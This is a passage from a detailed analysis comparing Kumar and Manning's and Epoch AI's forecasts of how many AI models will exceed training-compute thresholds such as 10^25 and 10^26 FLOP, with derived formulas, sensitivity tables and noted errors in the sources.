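Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest model's, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k is the allocation gradient, which Kumar and Manning sample between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute receive a tenth of the total, and the other 90% goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest. As k rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the smaller models' share falls from 12.6% to 7.9%.

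The last step converts compute into a count of models. Kumar and Manning divide the range of model sizes into bands and draw models at random from each band until they have used up that band's compute. They then count the models above each threshold. They repeat the procedure 1,000 times and report the median count with a 90% prediction interval.

### The forecasts

The table gives the median cumulative counts, with the 90% intervals in brackets.

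| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast intervals widen quickly. For models above 10^25 FLOP, the upper end is twice the lower end in 2025 and three times the lower end in 2028. The intervals also extend further above the median than below it, because the count can be much higher if the largest model uses a small share of training compute, but can only fall to a few models a year if that share is large.

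Kumar and Manning expect the number of models that meet a frontier-relative threshold to stay nearly constant. They forecast 14 to 16 releases each year from 2025 to 2028 with training compute within one order of magnitude of the largest model's. Over the same period, they expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP released each year to roughly double.

### Why the near-frontier count stays flat

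Both results follow from how the method divides compute. The derivation below starts from the method's assumptions, with k set to 1 to simplify the mathematics.

Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in one year and the largest model takes a fifth of it, or 2×10^26 FLOP. Models between 2×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP receive 90% of the compute. Within that band, smaller models are more common than larger ones, and the average model uses about 39% of the largest model's compute, or 7.8×10^25 FLOP. The band therefore holds about 11.5 models. The next band down, from 2×10^24 to 2×10^25 FLOP, receives a tenth as much compute, but its average model also uses a tenth as much, so it holds about 11.5 models too, as does every other order of magnitude below it.

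The general formula comes from dividing the sizes into very narrow bands. Let T be the year's training compute for released models, M the compute of the largest model, t the threshold and s the largest-model share, which equals M ÷ T. When k is 1, a band of width dm receives T × dm of compute. Each model in the band takes m × M, so the band holds (T ÷ M) × dm ÷ m models. Adding up all the bands from the threshold to the largest model gives:

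annual count above t = (T ÷ M) × ln(M ÷ t) = ln(M ÷ t) ÷ s

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest model, M ÷ t is 10 and the count is 2.303 ÷ s. The midpoint of the range from 0.05 to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale is 0.158, which gives 14.6 models a year, close to the forecast of 14 to 16. (Setting the largest model's compute aside first and counting that model separately would give 13.3.)

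Total compute cancels out of the near-frontier count. If developers have ten times as much compute, the largest model and the threshold both become ten times larger, so the compute spent on models between them is enough to train the same number of models. The flat forecast therefore follows from assuming that the largest-model share has no trend, and it would be the same whether total compute grew by 2 times a year or by 10.

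Kumar and Manning's counts for 2020 to 2023 are a rough check on the division of compute. They found 17 models within half an order of magnitude of the largest, 53 within one and 77 within one and a half. The middle figure averages 13 a year, which agrees well with the formula. The widest band holds 1.45 times as many models as the middle one, close to the 1.5 that an even spread would produce. But the narrowest band holds only a third as many models as the middle one, when it should hold about half, and varying k between 0.9 and 1.1 changes the expected fraction by at most three percentage points.

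In those years, fewer models came close to the largest ones in training compute than the method assumes. Four years of small counts are weak evidence of a lasting pattern. If the pattern persists, forecasts for a threshold just below the frontier will tend to be too high, while forecasts for much lower thresholds will be less affected.

### Why counts above a fixed threshold speed up

When the threshold stays still, M ÷ t grows along with the largest model. The annual count depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so each multiplication of M adds a fixed number of models. If M grows 4.1 times a year, the addition is:

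ln(4.125) ÷ 0.158 ≈ 9 models

Each year therefore brings about nine more new models than the year before. Because the annual count rises by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage, the cumulative count grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially. Kumar and Manning describe this growth as superlinear but subexponential in the abstract of a later workshop version.

The formula reproduces their medians almost exactly when it starts from 4 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, total training compute of 1.35×10^26 FLOP in that year, and a largest model of 3.8×10^25 FLOP in 2024 (Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B). The starting total is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimates for the four 2023 models add up to about 1.03×10^26 FLOP. From 2025, the largest model uses 15.8% of each year's training compute.

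| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest model (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | Cumulative, formula | Cumulative, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.6×10^26 | 3.8×10^25 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| 2025 | 2.3×10^27 | 3.6×10^26 | 23 | 46 | 45 |
| 2026 | 9.5×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 | 32 | 78 | 77 |
| 2027 | 2.9×10^28 | 4.6×10^27 | 39 | 117 | 117 |
| 2028 | 1.2×10^29 | 1.9×10^28 | 48 | 165 | 165 |

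The annual count rises by only seven in 2027 because the share of compute spent on training falls that year. The same starting values give 8 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, 25 by the end of 2026 and 83 by the end of 2028, compared with the published 7, 24 and 81. A forecaster without the simulation code can therefore approximate the central forecast in a spreadsheet, but not the intervals.

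Under the formula, once the largest model is above 10^26 FLOP, the number of new models above that threshold is always 14.6 a year lower than the number above 10^25, because the thresholds are one order of magnitude apart. The gap between the cumulative counts therefore widens steadily while their ratio shrinks. Raising a regulatory threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 would have excluded about 64% of that year's new models, but the same change at the start of 2028 would exclude only 30% of the new models in 2028. The formula gives a total of about 31 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028.

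These figures leave out the many smaller models that have no compute estimate.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption in the formula at a time shows how much each affects the forecast. The results below are cumulative counts for the end of 2028. The 2024 values are the same as in the previous table, and each change applies from 2025 onwards.

| Assumption changed | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
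|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 83 |
| Largest-model share of 0.05 | 377 | 170 |
| Largest-model share of 0.2 | 140 | 70 |
| Largest-model share of 0.5 | 77 | 35 |
| Compute grows 2.25 times a year | 126 | 44 |
| Compute grows 3.4 times a year | 152 | 71 |
| Compute grows 6.3 times a year | 191 | 110 |
| Training stays at 40% of compute after 2026 | 168 | 86 |
| Training falls to 20% of compute from 2027 | 159 | 78 |
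| Allocation gradient of 0.9 | 198 | 91 |
| Allocation gradient of 1.1 | 141 | 76 |

The largest-model share affects the forecast far more than any other input, changing the count above 10^25 FLOP by a factor of almost five between the two ends of its range. Kumar and Manning's range is wide because the share can change sharply from year to year. With the starting values above, the largest model accounted for 37% of training compute in 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 7% in 2024, when no developer is known to have trained anything larger. In its median scenario, Epoch AI expects total training compute to be about five times that of the largest run, which implies a share of about 20%. Using that share and changing nothing else would lower Kumar and Manning's 2028 forecast from 165 models to 140.

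The interval also depends on whether a simulation draws the share once or every year. If the share is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale and stays the same for four years, uncertainty in the share alone produces a 90% range of about 83 to 347 models. Drawing a new share each year narrows the range, because years with many models offset years with few. Anyone rebuilding the forecast therefore has to decide how long a concentrated or dispersed period is likely to last.

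Reducing the largest model's share of total training compute can raise or lower the number of models above a threshold. It leaves more compute for other models, but it also makes the largest one smaller, and the sizes of all the others are set relative to it. The count peaks when the largest model is about 2.7 times the threshold (the number e). For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025, with total training compute of 2.3×10^27 FLOP, a share of 0.05 gives fewer than 3 models because the largest is barely above the threshold. A share of 0.12 gives the maximum of about 8, and a share of 0.5 gives about 5. Forecasts for a newly crossed threshold are therefore less sensitive to the share when it is high, but they can fall sharply if the largest model is smaller than expected.

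Growth in total compute has a modest effect on the count above 10^25 FLOP because the count depends on the logarithm of total compute. Doubling a year's training compute adds about 4.4 models to that year's count above any threshold that the largest model has already passed. Using either of the two growth rates that Kumar and Manning average, instead of the average itself, changes the 2028 total by 13 models in one direction or 26 in the other. The effect is proportionally larger above 10^26 FLOP, where there are fewer models.

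The fraction of compute that goes to training matters even less. The calculation starts from the training compute of 2023, so a constant fraction of 20% would give the same forecast as a constant 40%. Only a change in the fraction affects the forecast, and the assumed fall from 40% to 30% removes fewer than four models by the end of 2028.

For values of k other than 1, the same reasoning gives a slightly longer formula:

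annual count above t = (k ÷ s) × (1 − (t ÷ M)^(k − 1)) ÷ (k − 1)

The allocation gradient, k, barely affects the number of models near the frontier. Within one order of magnitude of the largest model, the formula gives 14.7 models a year when k is 0.9 and 14.3 when it is 1.1. The difference grows with distance from the frontier. In 2028, when 10^25 FLOP is more than three orders of magnitude below the largest model, the annual count above that threshold is 64 when k is 0.9 and 37 when it is 1.1. Estimating k accurately therefore matters mainly for forecasts at low thresholds.

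### Errors to watch for in the paper

Kumar and Manning's paper contains several slips that could mislead someone copying its numbers. Two tables meant to show different sensitivity tests are identical, so at least one was probably pasted in by mistake. The caption of the table on growth rates reverses the two weights. Anyone who followed the caption would get growth of 5.6 times a year and, according to the formula, about 184 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

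Some figures presented as percentages are actually fractions, so a value such as 0.4 may mean 40%. The average model sizes in the toy example, which shows how to turn compute into a number of models, are off by a factor of ten. The number of models in a band is the band's compute divided by the average size, so reusing these sizes would make the count wrong by the same factor.

None of this appears to have affected the main forecasts, which the formula reproduces independently. In January 2026, the preprint's version history still listed only the original version from April 2025, and the workshop abstract repeats the forecasts for 2028.

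### One company's growth or the whole industry's

A more serious problem is that two of the inputs describe a single company. Dean's rate of 3.4 is the growth in compute available to the leading AI company, for which he used OpenAI as the model. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by only 2.25 times a year, from annual gains of 1.65 times in chip production and 1.35 times in chip efficiency. The rest of the company's growth came from taking a larger share of that stock, which he projected to rise by about 1.5 times a year:

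2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

The fractions of compute spent on training also match Dean's figures for the leading company, which are 40% through 2026, 30% in early 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. He describes this part as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The sensitivity results show that errors in these fractions have little effect on the forecast, and the growth rate deserves more attention.

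Later data are closer to Dean's figure for the world. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a weaker source that builds on Dean's work, puts current growth at a factor of about 2.2 a year and projects that it will slow to 1.25 by 2031.

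A growth rate above the world average is defensible because frontier models come from a small group of developers whose compute may grow faster than everyone else's. Dean projected that leading AI companies would have 20 to 40 times as much compute in December 2027 as in December 2024, which is growth of 2.7 to 3.4 times a year. He expected Google, for example, to increase the share of its AI chips used for developing advanced AI from about 30% to 90%. With growth of 2.7 to 3.4 times a year, the formula gives 138 to 152 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A rate of 4.1 is harder to defend, though it raises the forecast only slightly, to 165.

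However, the method assumes that the largest-model share has no trend, and this share may rise if the leading developers are gaining a larger share of the world's compute. The formula gives very different results if total training compute grows with the world's compute stock at 2.25 times a year, apart from the assumed shift away from training in 2027, and the largest-model share rises from 0.158 in 2025 by a factor of 1.5 each year.

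| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-model share | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP | 19 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| New models within one order of magnitude of the largest | 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

In this case, the cumulative count above 10^25 FLOP reaches about 86 by the end of 2028, which is about half of Kumar and Manning's median and below their 90% interval. The annual count falls even though the largest model's training compute grows almost thirtyfold in three years. The forecast that counts above a fixed threshold will accelerate therefore depends on the largest-model share staying roughly constant.

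The case is deliberately extreme, because a company that gains compute may train more models with it instead of one larger model. In Epoch AI's data since 2010, the number of models near the largest training run has drifted up. But current trends do push towards concentration, with frontier training compute growing fivefold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. If training kept a constant part of all compute, the largest model's share of training compute would double every year. Starting from 16%, it would exceed 100% in less than three years. Before then, either the largest runs must grow more slowly or developers must move compute to training from other uses.

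## Forecasting counts from the largest training run

Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025 starts with the size of the largest training run instead of a total budget. Epoch AI projects how much compute the largest run of each year will use and how many notable models developers will release, then uses historical data to estimate how far the other models will fall below the largest. It runs this as a simulation, but the average result follows a short formula:

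annual count above t = N × F(d)

N is the number of notable models released in the year, and d is how many orders of magnitude the threshold t is below the largest run. F(d) is the share of the year's models within d orders of magnitude of the largest. If the largest run takes 10^28 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26, d is 2, and the count is the number of models with at least a hundredth of the largest one's compute.

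The forecast has six inputs. The 2025 values for the two model counts are calculated backward from Epoch AI's 2030 values and growth rates.

| Input | Starting value | Growth in the median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run | about $3 billion, start of 2025 | to $200 billion by 2030 |
| Hardware price-performance | Nvidia H100 at $24,000–48,000, July 2023 | 1.3 times a year |
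| Duration of the largest run | 100 days | about 13% a year |
| Notable models released per year | about 71 in 2025 | 18% a year, to 162 in 2030 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 6 or 7 in 2025 | 11% a year, to 11 in 2030 |
| Spread of models below the largest run | pattern of 2010 to 2024 | none |

### From dollars to FLOP

The first three inputs give the size of the largest run:

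largest run = investment × price-performance × duration

Investment means the purchase price of the computing cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. It isn't the cost of the training run, since a developer can use the same cluster for several runs. Price-performance is the number of FLOP per second that a dollar of this hardware achieves in practice. Epoch AI starts from the H100. The chip became available in September 2022, but Epoch AI dates it to July 2023 because developers have typically taken about ten months to release models trained on a new chip.

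The starting values can be checked against a real model. At about $34,000 per chip, the middle of the price range on a logarithmic scale, $3 billion buys roughly 88,000 H100s. Each achieves about 5×10^14 FLOP per second, which is half its peak speed at 16-bit precision or a quarter of its peak at 8-bit. In 100 days, or 8.64×10^6 seconds, they perform:

88,000 × 5×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.8×10^26 FLOP

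Adding 18 months of price-performance improvement, from July 2023 to the start of 2025, raises this figure to 5.6×10^26 FLOP. Training Grok-3, the largest model of early 2025, took an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, so the starting point is about right.

Leading chips become about 1.4 times as fast each year, but their price also rises by up to 20%, so price-performance grows 1.3-fold. Epoch AI considers two extremes for the length of the longest training runs. Competition to release models quickly might keep them at 100 days, or they might lengthen by 31% a year and level off after 2030 at about nine months. The median path between these extremes has runs lasting about 184 days by 2030.

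This calculation assumes that a developer devotes its whole cluster to one run for the entire period. That was reasonable for Grok-3, but it may not hold for the much larger sites of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several users.

### From the largest run to a count

To see how other models compare with the largest, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model was above or below the line. It then shifted these distances so that the model furthest above the line represented the largest run. In the resulting distribution, a few models are near the top and many more were trained with much less compute. The distribution varies a lot from year to year but has no clear trend over time.

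The number of models this distribution places near the frontier may not match the number assumed for a future year. Epoch AI therefore adjusts the distribution to produce the assumed number without changing the total or the size of the largest run. A simulation then draws the year's models at random from the adjusted distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Suppose the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, developers release 80 notable models, and the forecaster expects 8 of them to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical shares below are invented.

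| Training compute (FLOP) | Historical share | Models before reshaping | Models after reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 5% | 4 | 8 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 25% | 20 | 18.9 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 30% | 24 | 22.7 |
| Below 10^24 | 40% | 32 | 30.3 |

Doubling the top band from 4 models to 8 leaves 72 for the other bands, so each of those shrinks by about 5%. Epoch AI's own procedure, which truncates the distribution, is more complicated. The expected count above 10^26 FLOP is 8, but the simulation draws models at random, and more than nine in ten results fall between 4 and 13.

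The answer of 8 is the number the forecaster assumed. When the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, the count equals the near-frontier input, and no other step affects it.

That changes as the frontier moves on. Suppose that in the following year the largest run grows fourfold to 4×10^27 FLOP, the total number of models grows by 18% to 94, and the near-frontier number grows by 11% to 8.9. The threshold of 10^26 is now 1.6 orders of magnitude below the largest run. All the near-frontier models exceed it, as does 60% of the next band if models are evenly spread within it on a logarithmic scale:

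8.9 + 0.6 × 22.5 ≈ 22 models

The count has almost tripled, although developers released only 18% more models.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI varies investment and the two model counts between scenarios and keeps the other three inputs the same. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Epoch AI's growth rates. The counts above 10^26 FLOP are cumulative.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
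|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First models above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Notable models released from 2025 to 2029 | about 290 | about 510 | about 830 |
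| Share of those above 10^26 FLOP | 21% | 46% | 63% |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers use the clusters they are already building, but investment then levels off, and only one or two companies keep training models at the largest scale. The number of notable models grows by a steady three or four a year. Epoch AI concedes that weak investment and high concentration won't necessarily occur together, but combines them because that gives the lowest count.

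In the median scenario, past trends continue to 2030, after which shortages of power and chips slow the growth of investment to 20% a year. The cumulative count of models above 10^26 FLOP is about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. It triples in 2026 but grows only about 1.7-fold a year in 2028 and 2029. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear a year later than those above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

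In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and bring in trillions of dollars. Many developers benefit, and 18% of notable models come close to the largest training run. Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to match a July 2024 forecast by its own staff, whose average 90th-percentile estimate was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

Epoch AI gives no probability that the count will fall between 61 and 528, so the range is not a prediction interval. It gives an 80% interval for each scenario, but these intervals cover only the uncertainty in price-performance, duration and the spread of models. Someone who needs the probability of more than 300 models, for example, would have to assign a probability to each scenario or put ranges on all six inputs.

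Epoch AI also surveyed 13 of its staff on 24 March 2025, asking for their 10th-percentile, median and 90th-percentile forecasts of investment in the largest training run in 2028 and of the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The scenarios roughly matched the average answers. This is weak support for the scenarios, because colleagues who work with the same data are likely to make the same mistakes, but it does show that the scenarios weren't one person's unusual opinion.

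### The electricity check

The scenarios specify investment in only one training run, so Epoch AI checked whether the world could power all the others too. It added up the training compute of every projected model in a year, worked out how many of the latest chips, running all year, would be needed, and multiplied by the power each chip uses. In the median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run.

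Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios required implausible amounts of power in 2030. Epoch AI therefore lowered the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. With these lower costs, training would need about 1 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030 in the median scenario, and 5 GW in 2026 and 700 GW in 2030 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have about 100 GW by 2030, so the median scenario would use about half of that for training.

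The aggressive scenario is much harder to believe. Its hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half the annual output of the United States. Epoch AI also contradicts itself when defending the scenario's 700 GW. It first says a report by RAND, an American research organisation, presents forecasts of 45 to 327 GW for global AI demand in 2030, but later gives the report's highest estimate as around 700 GW and uses that to call the scenario plausible but unlikely. If 327 GW is the correct maximum, training alone would need more than twice the highest forecast for all AI.

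The 50 GW figure is easier to support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 large AI computing systems. Extending its trends to June 2030 gives a system that costs $200 billion and draws 9 GW, and five times that power is 45 GW. The result would be roughly half as large if developers used the same chips for consecutive six-month runs, so 50 GW may be too high.

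A 9 GW cluster is also closer to being built than it was in 2025. The largest data centre tracked by Epoch AI had just over 1 GW of power for computing in November 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the largest site's power then doubled each year, it would reach about 9 GW in mid-2030. If no single site reaches 9 GW, Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training runs over several locations.

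More recent power data also weaken the case for cutting the median investment. Epoch AI compared its 2026 figures with an estimate of 11 GW for all AI data centres in 2024. By late 2025, AI data centres were using about 29.6 GW, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by Business Today (2026). The two estimates may not be fully comparable, but growth of about 35% a year from 29.6 GW would be enough to reach 100 GW by 2030. Power could therefore exceed what Epoch AI allowed for, although serving customers may use most of the increase.

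### Which inputs matter, and when

Epoch AI tested each input by moving it between a low and a high value, holding the others fixed, and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The input with the largest effect depends on the year.

At first, the forecast depends mostly on the assumed number of models near the largest training run, because 10^26 FLOP is itself near the frontier. In the worked example, this assumption determines almost the entire count. After 2028, the frontier is far above 10^26 FLOP in all three scenarios, and most models over the threshold are no longer near the largest run. By 2030, the assumed number of near-frontier models hardly affects the forecast.

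The total number of models becomes more important over the same period. In 2025 only the very largest models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but by 2030 that is an average amount of compute for a notable model. Doubling the total in 2030 would therefore add many more models above the threshold than doubling it in 2025.

The assumed spread of models affects the count in every scenario. Epoch AI compared the spreads from 2010 and 2017, two very different years, and found that the choice could change the count by up to a factor of two. That is almost as large as the difference between the median and aggressive totals for 2030. Epoch AI still used the same spread in every scenario because readers would find changes to it hard to interpret, whereas they can easily picture a $30 billion cluster.

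Investment has a smaller effect than these inputs, even though it ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion. Doubling the compute of the largest run raises every model's compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the count gains only models that were less than a factor of two below the threshold. Price-performance and duration have even smaller effects because they are much less uncertain than investment.

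Since the forecast was made, Epoch AI has found that frontier training runs grew longer by about 40% a year after 2020, three times the rate in the median scenario. On that trend, runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. A nine-month run in 2030 would use only about 1.5 times as much compute as the 184-day run in the median scenario, so the longer runs would hardly change the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

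### Numbers that don't fit together

The median scenario supposedly continues a trend in which investment triples every year. Starting from $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, tripling would give $729 billion by the beginning of 2030. Reaching $200 billion requires much slower growth:

(200 ÷ 3)^(1/5) ≈ 2.3 times a year

Even the original $300 billion implies growth of only 2.5 times a year, so the electricity check doesn't explain the gap. Investment growth is closest to threefold in the aggressive scenario, at 3.2 times a year.

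The same problem affects the size of the largest run. Epoch AI writes that its inputs sustain growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year, but those inputs are annual growth of 2.3 times in investment, 1.3 times in price-performance and 1.13 times in duration, which multiply to only 3.4. Over five years, the largest run would become about 460 times as large at the slower rate and about 2,100 times as large at the faster one. Epoch AI's later assessment, *AI in 2030*, projects a figure between these, with the largest models of 2030 using 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was written.

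Epoch AI derived the threefold rate from the growth of training compute, not from spending records, by removing the effects of better hardware and longer runs. It probably arrived at "about 3x" by dividing compute growth of 4.6 times a year by 1.3 for hardware and 1.13 for duration, which gives 3.1. But the 1.13 reflects the 13% annual growth in duration that it expects in future. Using the 40% a year it later measured for the past gives investment growth of about 2.5 times a year.

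Direct evidence also favours the slower rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025. They start from a higher figure, $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025, and so reach the same $200 billion in 2030. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Dividing by the yearly gain in price-performance, which Epoch AI now puts at a factor of 1.49, gives spending growth by a factor of about 2.2 a year, or 2.5 with the older estimate of 1.3.

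Some published growth rates are higher, but they measure training costs rather than investment. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) put growth in the cost of training the largest models at about 2.8 times a year, and Epoch AI put it at 3.5 in November 2026. A longer run costs more, even on the same cluster. If hardware costs grow 1.9 times a year and run durations grow 1.4 times, training costs grow about 2.7 times, so the 2.8 figure is compatible with the slower growth in investment. The $200 billion figure is therefore more credible than the growth rate that supposedly leads to it.

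In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, but by September 2026 Epoch AI already put the capital cost of one site, used by Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. That total presumably covers buildings and power equipment as well as computing hardware, and Anthropic may not use the whole site for one run. Even so, $30 billion now looks low as a limit on investment.

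Smaller discrepancies concern the model counts:

- Epoch AI gives both 140 and 162 notable models for 2030 at the same 18% growth, and doesn't explain the difference. Using 140 and lowering the earlier years in proportion would reduce the median count above 10^26 FLOP from 235 to about 203.
- It gives the past growth in notable models as 18% a year in one table and 20% in the next.
- It describes investment in 2030 as uncertain by a factor of about 300, but the scenarios differ by a factor of 33.
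- The median count of 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 is higher than the inputs suggest. For most of 2025, a tenth of the largest run was less than 10^26, so no more than the 6 or 7 near-frontier models should have qualified.

None of these would change the forecast as much as replacing one year's spread of models with another's.

### Fixing the number of models or the compute

Kumar and Manning assume the total training compute and the largest model's share of it, then calculate the number of models. Epoch AI instead assumes the number of models and calculates the total compute, so a forecaster can use each method to check the other.

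The two methods give similar estimates of total compute. Epoch AI's inputs imply a largest run of about 2×10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, and a total five times as large, or 10^30 FLOP a year. Extending Kumar and Manning's growth rates to the same date also gives a total of about 10^30 FLOP a year. By then, the methods also give similar counts of models within one order of magnitude of the largest. If the largest model takes a fifth of the compute, the formula derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions gives 11.5 such models, and Epoch AI assumes 11.

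Their counts above 10^26 FLOP start close together and then diverge. In the table, Kumar and Manning's figures for 2027 and 2029 come from that formula because they published no median for those years.

| Cumulative count above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | about 49 | about 80 |
| End of 2029 | about 125 | 235 |

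The difference comes from models well below the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 50 new models exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2027, and only about 8 of them are near the largest run. The other 42 or so must fall between 10^26 FLOP and a tenth of the largest run. Since no model exceeds 10^28 FLOP until 2028, that range is at most one order of magnitude wide. Kumar and Manning's method puts only about 15 models in each order of magnitude, a number that doesn't grow over time.

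Both forecasts can be consistent with the same total compute because smaller models use so little of it. In 2028 and 2029 together, Epoch AI projects about 155 new models above the threshold, while the formula gives about 75. If the 80 extra models took 10^27 FLOP each, they would need 8×10^28 FLOP, or about 13% of the training compute available in those two years under Kumar and Manning's growth rates. A compute budget limits the number of models near the frontier but hardly limits the number of models a hundred times smaller. Kumar and Manning's low count depends on their assumption that developers will devote little compute to such models.

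The methods also respond differently when compute or the number of releases exceeds expectations. If developers acquire twice as much compute as expected, Kumar and Manning's method adds only four or five models a year. In Epoch AI's method, the extra compute makes the same models larger, and the count can never exceed the assumed number of releases. If developers instead release twice as many models of every size, Epoch AI's count doubles. Under Kumar and Manning's method, developers can release more models with the same compute only by dividing it differently, usually by giving the largest model a smaller share.

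The choice of method makes little difference to the forecast number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, but it almost doubles the forecast for the end of 2029. Epoch AI's higher figure for 2029 depends on the number of notable models continuing to grow by 18% a year. That is a demanding assumption for models one to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, which are less likely to be notable. Developers may well train 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by then, but a database limited to notable models could include far fewer.

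## Developments that could break the projections

Kumar and Manning made their forecast in the spring of 2025, as did Epoch AI, and both assumed that developers would keep dividing compute and releasing models much as they did then. Several things have changed since. Some of these changes affect how many large models developers train, while others affect only how many of those models outsiders can count. Either kind can make a forecast fail when it is scored on public data.

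### A slower frontier or a larger share

The formula derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions gives a sense of scale:

annual count above t = ln(M ÷ t) ÷ s

Here M is the training compute of the year's largest model, t is the threshold and s is the largest-model share. Suppose the largest model of 2025 took 5×10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4 did, and s is 0.158, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range. If M grows fourfold a year, it reaches 2×10^27 FLOP in 2026, and the count above 10^26 FLOP for that year is:

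ln(20) ÷ 0.158 ≈ 19 models

If M only doubles, it reaches 10^27 FLOP and the count is ln(10) ÷ 0.158, or about 15. Doubling s to 0.316 halves the count for any given M.

| New models above 10^26 FLOP | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run grows 4 times a year | 19 | 28 | 37 | 83 |
| Largest run grows 2 times a year | 15 | 19 | 23 | 57 |
| Largest run stays at 5×10^26 FLOP | 10 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
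| Growth of 4 times a year, share doubled | 9 | 14 | 18 | 42 |
| Growth of 2 times a year, share doubled | 7 | 9 | 12 | 28 |

Slower growth cuts the three-year total by about a third, with the loss rising from 4 models in the first year to 13 in the third. A larger share halves the count immediately.

The slower rows assume that total training compute slows along with the largest run, but slower growth in the largest run doesn't necessarily mean fewer large models. If total compute kept growing fourfold a year while the largest run only doubled, the largest model's share would halve every year and the difference would go to other models. The count would then be 29 in 2026 and 76 in 2027. This is an extreme case, because the share would fall to 0.04 by 2027, below Kumar and Manning's whole range.

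### Compute moving away from base training runs

Every GPT generation before GPT-5 took more compute to train than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on the base training run as on further training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made further training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the base training, for example by spending $20 million on it instead of $200 million, with $2 million of further training in both cases.

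A tenfold saving in base training can remove a model from a count based on compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 FLOP to train. An equally good model with a tenth of the base training would take about 7×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, so this example only roughly indicates how far a count by compute can differ from a count by capability.

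The saving should also shrink with time. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can scale up the compute for further training tenfold every four months. At that rate, further training that started at 1% of the base run's compute would match the base run after eight months and then make up most of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

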